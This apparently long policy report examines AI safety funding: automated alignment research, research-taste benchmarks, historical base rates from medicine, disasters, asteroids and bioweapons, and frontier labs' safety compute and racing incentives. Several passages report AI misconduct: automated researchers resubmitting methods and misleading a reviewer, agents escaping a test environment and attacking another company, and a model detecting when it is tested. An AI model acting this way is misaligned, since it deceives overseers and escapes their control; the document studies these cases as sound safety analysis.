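Wealth from AI may also come too late to help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI progresses from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. Safety work should then come early, because knowledge gained at the start reduces all the danger that follows, and the danger ends with the period. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan assumes these starting risks rather than estimating them. But if the dangerous period is anywhere near that short, a society that waits for AI to make it rich before funding safety work will spend its money after the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened.

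Rapid growth could bring the turning point forward. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips a decade of danger. In a newer version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may be high.

This argument is strongest when the danger comes from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, and weaker when each new invention brings its own danger, as training a more capable AI system might. If every such step carries a fixed risk, taking the steps faster doesn't reduce the total risk. Speed then helps only if it also leads people to take more precautions.

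General economic growth also explains little of the recent increase in AI safety funding. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, while the funders on Manifund's list expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025.

In principle, the effect of wealth doesn't depend on visible harm, because the planner in the model has an accurate figure for the risk and responds to that. Real governments have only estimates, which differ by a factor of more than 100. A rich society that trusts the lowest estimates, or ignores them all until something goes wrong, will not buy much protection against an unprecedented danger.

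### AI systems as safety researchers

AI can also add to safety resources by doing safety research itself. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, needs skilled staff who are scarce and expensive. Anthropic argues that automating this research is increasingly important if safety research is to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that this can work. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the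 code. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scored the result on three to five tests. The agents could read one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the new method closed. The evaluator combined the tests so that a method got no credit unless it improved results on all of them, and it rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

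The leading methods improved all ten models on a further test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in almost all the open-ended conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. But giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, which suggests they didn't need much guidance on this kind of problem.

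An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Not counting the chips, five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. At these prices, $1 million buys about 250,000 hours of agents' work or 6,700 hours of researchers' work. For problems like these, the number of human staff could soon be a poor measure of how much safety research is under way.

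An early experiment with a much stronger model was also encouraging. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable system. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

#### Choosing what to work on

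A large supply of labour does little good if it goes to the wrong projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good safety research from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a set of research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. A model then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

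The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on average, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would score 77%. There were only 92 pairs, so 60% means about 55 correct choices, nine more than the average from guessing. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, so the best score may be partly luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both are among the best models at general tasks for AI agents.

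The gap may still close. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. The human figure is an estimate, and a stricter calculation on 50 of the pairs gives 83%. The researchers' preferences also don't show which projects would have succeeded.

Tests outside AI safety point to a similar weakness. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a recent paper, propose five cheap experiments and choose the best one. It found no evidence that the agents' choice was better than the experiment they had written first. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with recent human papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. So for now, people probably still have to decide which safety problems deserve the extra labour.

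#### Errors that nobody detects

Automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues didn't report any method from these attempts as a success. But they can count only the cheating they detected, and they say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

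The problem is worse for tasks where no test can settle whether the work is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such tasks are common in alignment research and that human approval is not enough to show that an answer is correct. Agents could therefore make the same mistake repeatedly without anyone noticing, and a company could release a dangerous system because the research appeared to show that it was safe. An agent with harmful goals could make such mistakes deliberately, so automated research would be least trustworthy when the risk was highest.

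Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. For example, AI might do measurable tasks ten times as fast as people but not speed up other tasks at all. If measurable tasks take up half of the time in safety research, that research would become about 1.8 times as fast. If they take up 90% of the time in capability research, it would become about 5.3 times as fast. Safety researchers would get much more done than before but still fall behind. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that each safety experiment will be slow, because the most serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days.

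Unlike public concern, the supply of safety labour from AI agents can grow without any visible harm, because better AI makes the agents more productive. The same progress increases much of the danger, so safety labour and danger could rise together. But companies still have to assign the agents to safety work. If a company always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, doubling its total computing power will double the amount used for safety, but its capability research will double as well.

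Dangers without early warning are the hardest case here too, because without a test, the agents have no score to improve. Some failures have no test because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. Chen and colleagues propose training AI to predict the failures of the next generation of models from failures in earlier ones. If that worked, people could prepare for some dangers before seeing them. Until then, human researchers have to imagine the failures and design the tests, and cheap automated labour can't make up for a shortage of people who do this well.

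## Do societies usually spend on risks in proportion to their size?

Governments have paid for protection against disease, storms and asteroids for decades, and their record is a base rate for what to expect with AI. The best data are on medical research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, publishes what it spends on each disease, and epidemiologists estimate how much harm each disease does. They usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability.

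In 1999 Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH funding with disease burden for 29 diseases. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) predicted funding better than the number of deaths or patients did, but explained only 39% of the variation. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with 2006 funding and found that DALYs explained 33%. On average, a disease with twice the burden of another received about 37% more money, whereas proportional funding would have given it 100% more. Some diseases were far from even this pattern.

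| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | DALYs lost | Funding per DALY | Gap from the funding that burden predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902m | 583,000 | $4,980 | +$2,474m |
| Diabetes | $1,038m | 1,473,000 | $705 | +$390m |
| Breast cancer | $718m | 684,000 | $1,050 | +$258m |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398m | 3,048,000 | $131 | −$490m |
| Injuries | $355m | 4,484,000 | $79 | −$691m |
| Depression | $335m | 4,564,000 | $73 | −$719m |
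| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67m | 1,647,000 | $41 | −$613m |

Diseases with richer charities and more news coverage also tended to get more public money. Gillum and colleagues could explain more of the variation in funding, 41%, when they added charity revenue to the burden figures. Campaigners may be influencing budgets, but charities and the NIH could also be responding to the same promising science.

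Funding follows changes in burden even less closely. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category in 2008 and 2019* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found almost no relationship between changes in burden and changes in funding across 46 diseases over those 11 years (a correlation of 0.08). The best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008, which explained 88% of the variation. Drug use disorders' share of the national burden grew by 58% and their funding by 25%, while dementia's share grew by 4% and its funding more than quadrupled.

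Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, report an even weaker link. DALYs explain about 13% of the variation in funding on average, and almost none if AIDS is included. Part of the difference arises because the earlier studies used logarithms, which reduce the influence of extreme cases, and Carter and Gevorkian did not. They trace the growth in dementia funding to a political decision in 2016, after which some researchers added references to Alzheimer's disease to barely related grants. The count of AI safety papers may be inflated for a similar reason.

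The NIH defends its spending by saying that it funds the best scientific opportunities, while critics accuse it of political favouritism, according to *Disease Funding and NIH Priority Setting*, a report for Congress (Johnson, 1998). In principle the NIH is right, because a budget should follow marginal returns, not the size of the problem. But Ballreich and colleagues doubt that the best opportunities stayed with the same diseases for 11 years. They suspect that researchers who have spent their careers on a disease help protect its budget.

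A better defence of AIDS funding is that burden figures include only the harm that remains after treatment, so a disease that research has helped to control will look overfunded. Successful AI safety spending could look wasteful for the same reason.

### Why voters reward relief and not preparedness

Medical research mostly deals with harm that is already happening. Preparing for natural disasters is closer to AI safety, since the money has to be spent before the damage occurs. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward such preparation. They matched county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties, such as frequent flooding or consistent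 Republican voting, wouldn't distort the result. They also removed the effect of national swings.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning, had no measurable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

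Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 in that cycle, and about $15 when they included later years. The margin of error for the first cycle is wide, from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, but even the lowest figure exceeds the cost. The next project would also save less than the average one if the government had already funded the most urgent projects.

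Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Doubt about which president deserved the credit didn't seem to be the main reason, because voters ignored preparedness projects even when these began and ended within a single presidential term. Shortsightedness didn't seem to explain it either, because the results were similar when they counted only spending in the year before the election. Voters also didn't respond to especially large projects. The clearest difference was between private and public benefits. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but relief spent on collective needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. AI safety is also a public good, so voters may not reward politicians for spending on it.

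Relief rose in counties that had suffered more disaster damage, but preparedness spending didn't rise significantly. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness more because they misunderstood its benefits than because they lacked experience with disasters. If AI follows this pattern, a serious incident could lead to generous help for victims but little prevention.

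The disaster figures are also relevant to whether neglect is a sign of good opportunities. Preparedness was neglected for a bad reason, which was that politicians gained nothing by funding it, and this left good opportunities open. AI safety's budget could be small for the same reason, although the disaster record can't establish that.

### Public attention and pandemic preparedness

The political scientist's usual account of why interest in a problem fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the public's sense of crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the idea, lists its five stages:

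1. The problem exists, and specialists may be worried, but the public pays little attention.
2. The public discovers the problem with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem leaves the centre of public attention, whether or not anyone has solved it.

The 1985 study found that governments' organisational activity on an issue peaks when public concern is highest or immediately afterwards. If nobody sets up an institution during that period, there may not be another chance to do so for years.

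Covid-19 is a hard test for the theory because few disasters have affected so many people so directly. Before the pandemic, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved a base budget of about $3.8 billion for 2020–21. The budget had risen to $4.97 billion by 2024–25, but the proposal for 2026–27 was $4.27 billion, 14% less, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal*. That is more cash than in 2020–21, but prices rose by more than a fifth in the meantime, so the proposed budget is smaller after inflation.

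The WHO's budget pays for much besides pandemics, and the immediate reason for the cut was the loss of money from the United States, its largest donor, over a political quarrel rather than boredom with the issue. American domestic policy fits Downs's account better. In September 2021 the White House proposed a plan of about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress never provided most of the money.

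Covid-19 raised spending only briefly. The third stage of the cycle, when people see how much action would cost, matters most for AI. Public alarm about AI has grown quickly while safety has cost taxpayers very little, and it is unclear how much support for safety work would last if it became expensive.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

Spending has followed analysis more closely in the search for near-Earth asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often objects of each size hit the Earth, and therefore which sizes account for most of the danger. By the early 1990s, they were arguing for a systematic search. In 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes.

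In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It reached the goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a city or a region. By that deadline NASA had found fewer than half of them.

Lack of money was the main reason. As late as 2009, the programme had only about $4 million a year. Congress had set a precise target without an adequate budget to meet it, but the target let everyone see how far behind the search was. By 2014 the budget had reached $40 million. In 2013 a meteor had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, which strengthened the case for funding, although most of the increase was already under way.

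The budget is now far larger. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304 million for planetary defence, up from $297 million, while proposing to cut planetary science as a whole by almost a third. Most of the money, $266 million, was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that a House committee wants at least $284 million for it the following year. Under NASA's request, planetary defence funding would fall to about $81 million a year once the telescope is finished, as it should when a budget is tied to a specific job.

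Asteroid defence has organised supporters too. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, thanked its members for helping to save NASA's budget. The head of another asteroid mission told the Arizona Daily Star that the mission's use for planetary defence had helped protect it from cancellation. Newly discovered objects also keep the subject in the news. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) describes the attention asteroid 2024 YR4 received in early 2025, when it appeared to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2032.

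Analysis succeeded here within one field, but not across fields. The United States spends about 28 times as much on planetary defence as on its AI testing centre, which has $11 million. By Chevalier's estimate, asteroid defence lowered the chance of an impact killing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. The most sceptical forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 15 in 100,000 per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Spending so much more on asteroids is hard to defend based on the size of the danger, but it could still be sensible if a telescope reduces risk far more reliably than AI testing does.

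### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of biological weapons, has 189 member states. Its support office has four staff and a budget of about $2.1 million a year, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty had about $94 million in 2025, roughly 45 times as much.

The biological treaty has no such body, as its support office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, explains in a 2025 background paper. The unit mainly organises meetings and helps states exchange information. In late 2022, after almost three years of Covid-19, the member states decided to increase the unit's staff from three people to four.

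Few governments would defend this level of spending as the right response to the danger. In December 2024 the United States suggested an organisation costing about half as much as the chemical weapons one, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), a report from the negotiations. That would have been around €41 million a year. But the talks work by consensus, so one country can block a decision. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes an annual meeting that opened and closed on the same day because Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the previous two years.

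By August 2026, delegates had settled most of the text of a package to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had five working days left, in December, before their mandate ran out. An Italian ambassador warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

The $2.1 million is a poor measure of what the world spends on countering biological weapons, because national programmes for biodefence and disease surveillance are much larger. More money might also not achieve much on its own. Extra staff could arrange more meetings and chase more reports, but they couldn't inspect a laboratory without powers that the member states have not agreed to give them. The budget is small partly because the states disagree about those powers.

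### What AI shares with these cases

The asteroid search may have done better because it had a measurable target, organised supporters, a vivid precedent and a low cost of less than a dollar a year per American. Comparing it with the other cases can suggest which of these features matter most, but there are too few cases to be sure.

The asteroid search had a target that made failure visible, which the other cases mostly lacked. The NIH, for example, has good figures on disease burden, but no rule requires it to close the funding gap for depression or lung disease by any date. A vivid precedent is clearly not enough to bring spending into line with risk, since Covid-19 was far more vivid than any recent asteroid but did not have that effect. Low cost is not enough either, since the biological weapons treaty would need little money for a proper staff and still lacks one. Organised supporters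 seem to bring in money, but they can direct it away from the largest dangers as easily as towards them.

The asteroid search also had the advantage that the United States could pay for it alone and didn't need anyone's permission. Strengthening the weapons treaty requires agreement among rivals, some of whom may not want inspectors in their laboratories.

AI safety now has organised supporters, including wealthy donors and a growing number of researchers. Unlike asteroid defence, it also has opponents with a financial motive, because AI companies can lose customers if testing delays a product. The attacks by autonomous agents in 2026 are a partial precedent for the disasters that safety work is mainly meant to prevent, but nothing on that scale has happened yet.

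AI safety testing and research are cheap by government standards. Ten times the American testing centre's present budget would be about a third of what NASA requested for planetary defence. Slowing AI development could require a far larger sacrifice, because it would also delay the benefits of AI.

Above all, AI lacks a measurable target. There is a finite number of asteroids of a given size, and once astronomers have found one and worked out its orbit, they don't have to find it again. But a new AI model can have dangers that its predecessor didn't, and may behave differently when it detects a test. A government could still set a target, such as testing every frontier model for a fixed list of dangerous abilities before release. Meeting it would show that the testers had done their work, but not how much risk they had removed. The target would at least make it clear if the testers had too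 little money, as the 140-metre target did for asteroid searches.

A single rich country can fund AI safety research and testing, as the United States did with the asteroid search, but international limits on AI would require rival countries to accept inspection. Judging by the biological weapons treaty, countries may not create an organisation able to enforce those limits even if they widely agree about the danger.

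## Do AI companies' safety budgets follow risk or profit?

AI companies have the most capable models, the chips needed to study them and many of the researchers who understand them best. Their safety work could matter more than all the safety work that donors and governments fund. But the companies publish little about how much they do, so outsiders have had to estimate it.

A Bloomberg columnist wrote in Mint in March 2026 that the leading AI companies had declined to say how many people they had working on safety. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

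Glass.ai defined safety work broadly. It counted people who protect models from attackers or try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, as well as those who study how to control advanced systems. It also included some people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. McAleese's narrower 2025 list had about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

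OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the estimate was too low, but none offered another number. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people reduce risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, since a search of public profiles will miss an engineer who spends half the week making a model refuse dangerous requests. But even if the true total were three times the estimate, only about a tenth of the four companies' staff would work on safety.

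Headcount is also a poor measure of what a team can achieve, because a small team can do important research if it has enough computing power. The columnist takes the fact that one person wrote most of the long document on how Anthropic's model Claude should behave as a sign of how little the company invests in safety. But the columnist also mentions that about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

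### How much computing power goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first useful figures on this question in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. From 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12%.

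Both figures are probably somewhat low. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips.

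Even 6% may be a lot of money. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Gan's figures from the company's stock market filing. If half of that paid for AI research, safety's 6% share was worth about $170 million in the quarter, or $670 million a year. The 13 philanthropic funders on Manifund's list gave $566 million in all of 2025. The safety compute estimate is rough, since it relies on a single week's data and assumes the one-half share, but it suggests that one company's safety compute could cost more than most of the world's philanthropic AI safety grants combined did a year earlier. Totals that leave out the companies may miss a large part of the field's resources.

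It is harder to say whether 6% is a lot compared with the danger. Anthropic considers the danger very serious. In a draft of its prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted about 80 of the 261 pages to risk factors, according to The Indian Express. But Anthropic didn't disclose in the draft what it spends on safety research. It said the returns on that spending were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

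The public version of the prospectus, from October, describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Gan notes that the company plans that pool as a whole and doesn't account for each use separately, so the 6% figure rests on best-effort labels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing on his blog, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so its wording may reflect what Anthropic thinks they want to hear more than what it will do.

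One week's data also can't show whether safety's share rises when the danger does. That requires repeated measurements, which Anthropic plans to publish regularly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every frontier company publish such measurements about every two weeks. Each company would log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose, describe a random sample of those it had classed as harmless, and let an outside auditor check the result. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also made them safer.

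In their invented example of such a disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to classifiers, which are programs that screen customers' requests for misuse. Classifiers have to run whenever customers use a model, so their cost grows with sales. A company can therefore spend more on protection every month without spending more on safety research, or the reverse, and a single figure for "safety" would hide the difference.

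### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. According to the terms Gan quotes, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years.

That was a fixed quantity, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its 2023 capacity for all four years and its total capacity doubled every year, safety would get less than 4% of the company's compute over the whole period. If capacity instead doubled every six months, as Anthropic's spending on compute did in the year to mid-2026, the share would be about 0.4%.

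According to Mint, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Sutskever and Leike left. Other teams may have used the promised compute, but outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power. OpenAI has also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

A fall in the risk can't explain the decision, since AI models were becoming more capable at the time. But that doesn't prove that OpenAI was protecting its profits. The team may have broken up because its leaders, who both left, disagreed with the rest of the company. The episode is better evidence that a company can easily abandon a voluntary pledge when it publishes no accounts and faces no penalty for breaking it.

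OpenAI later made a larger sacrifice that it had not promised. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, links the pause to an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says more specifically that OpenAI paused because it had found its new model, Astra, to be extremely good at hacking.

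Counts of safety staff and safety compute leave out pauses like this one, but a pause may cost more than both. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. Losing 4% of that to a late release would cost the company about $670 million, as much as the rough estimate for a whole year of its safety compute.

OpenAI's pause followed new evidence of danger, as we would expect if safety effort tracks risk. Profit could also explain the pause, since another escape might have led to lawsuits, new laws or lost customers. OpenAI's caution was also limited. It released Astra even though, according to Rodriguez, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

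### Safety that customers pay for

Profit and safety don't always conflict, because a business that uses an AI model wants a reliable one. In Tsoy's model of everyday failures, the provider and the competing businesses that use its AI act in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. It negotiates a fee with each business.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to pay for.
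4. The businesses compete for customers.

Training on more safety data makes accidents rarer, but with diminishing returns. The cost of accidents to a business is proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the AI model learns. If β is 0.5, for example, a business needs four times as much data to halve the cost of its accidents.

Competition leads travel agencies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The agency keeps the whole gain from those sales, but part of that gain is its rivals' loss.

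The provider is in a different position because it pays for safety training before it negotiates. Suppose $20 million of training would save each of three travel agencies $10 million, and each agency agrees to pay half of its saving in a higher fee. The provider would collect $15 million and lose $5 million, so it would rather not do the training, even though it would save the agencies $30 million in total. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety for either the provider or the businesses would raise investment. But a strict minimum would also cut their profits, and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

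In this example, the agencies want the safety training and pay for part of it. But agencies don't choose a travel chatbot for its refusal to help design a virus. If the chatbot did help, most of the victims would be people who had never dealt with the provider or the agency. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so its encouraging result about competition applies only to failures that the paying customer notices.

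Anthropic's finances suggest that paying customers can strongly influence an AI provider. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to The Indian Express. Those without one could switch providers within weeks if Claude kept corrupting their files, but no customer would have the same reason to leave if Claude became slightly more likely to help with a biological weapon.

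Lawsuits could only partly make up for this. Anthropic hopes for a stock market value of more than $2 trillion. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, so the company and its shareholders could lose at most about a fifth of that. If ten million people died, they could lose only 2%. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm that a company has a financial reason to prevent.

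Some safety work protects both customers and outsiders. A company that learns to make its agents follow instructions can sell more reliable agents, which may also be less likely to attack someone else's computers. A budget driven by profit can therefore reduce some serious dangers, but it is least likely to cover work that slows the product, delays its release, or addresses behaviour no customer has seen yet.

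### Racing

Competition can also reduce safety if companies care more about being first than about being reliable. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman make this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), one of several papers on AI races that Gan cites. In the paper, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system, and a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

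Suppose two equally good companies are racing for a prize worth $100 billion. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and can expect $50 billion on average. If one company cuts its precautions, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but its AI system then has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize. That company can still expect $72 billion (80% × 90% × $100 billion), while its careful rival can expect only $20 billion. The rival does better if it cuts precautions too, and then each company can expect $45 billion. Both are worse off than if both had been careful, and everyone else faces a 10% chance of catastrophe.

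In this example, a company does better by cutting precautions, whatever its rival does, as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 37.5%. Its safety budget would therefore be the same whether the risk was 1% or 30%. If the people in charge dread a catastrophe as much as they want the prize, the limit falls to about 19%. Real companies can cut precautions partially, so their safety budgets would probably start to rise at a somewhat lower risk.

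Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information can also increase it, because teams that know how close the race is may take more risks. Publishing how much compute each company uses for capability research could therefore add to the danger, although it would also make it easier for the companies to agree on limits.

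People inside the companies describe a similar trap. The July 2026 statement about this competitive pressure, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatories from frontier AI companies. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

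Such statements are also convenient for the companies, since they shift responsibility to governments and rivals. But some company documents support them. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic's draft prospectus says that new models bring in customers and revenue, and that staying competitive takes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Anthropic also expects that its published measurements would change if companies coordinated on the pace of development, so it apparently thinks competition affects how it uses its compute.

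AI companies do sometimes slow down despite the race. OpenAI's pause is one example, and Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. But these delays were limited in length, and the companies were near the front of the race. Anews reports that when OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on the most advanced AI in late November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards.

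An agreement between the companies could change the incentives, because each would lose less by being careful if its rivals were careful too. In the example above, both companies would gain $5 billion by keeping their precautions. But American competition law makes such an agreement risky. Holland & Knight warns that if competitors jointly promised to slow down until safety research catches up, courts could treat the promise as a deal to restrict output. Existing legal exemptions give only partial protection, so the companies would probably need government involvement or a new law.

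### Proposed minimum shares

If companies spend too little on safety, a government could require a minimum. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D spending, as Gan notes. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic uses for safety is less than a fifth of that share. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because budgets also pay for staff, and ethical use includes work that Anthropic might not count as safety.

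AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) goes further. One of its proposals would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so safety would receive at least five sixths of research compute. The proposal's main purpose is to slow AI development, and the additional safety research would use some of the chips this frees up.

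Any such minimum requires deciding what counts as safety research, which is difficult because companies could relabel capability work as safety work and much research improves both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with their safety compute. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

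The shares in these proposals refer to different totals, so the last column of this table shows each as a share of all compute. Where necessary, we assume that research uses half of a company's compute.

| Figure | Share for safety | Rough share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% of R&D compute | 3% |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of compute secured by then, over four years | Under 4%, if compute doubles yearly |
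| AI Futures Project, first step | 5% of all compute | 5% |
| Bengio, Hinton and others, 2024 | A third of R&D budgets | 17% |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% of all compute | 25% |

Anthropic would therefore have to use more compute for safety to meet even the cautious first step, unless it uses over four fifths of its compute for research.

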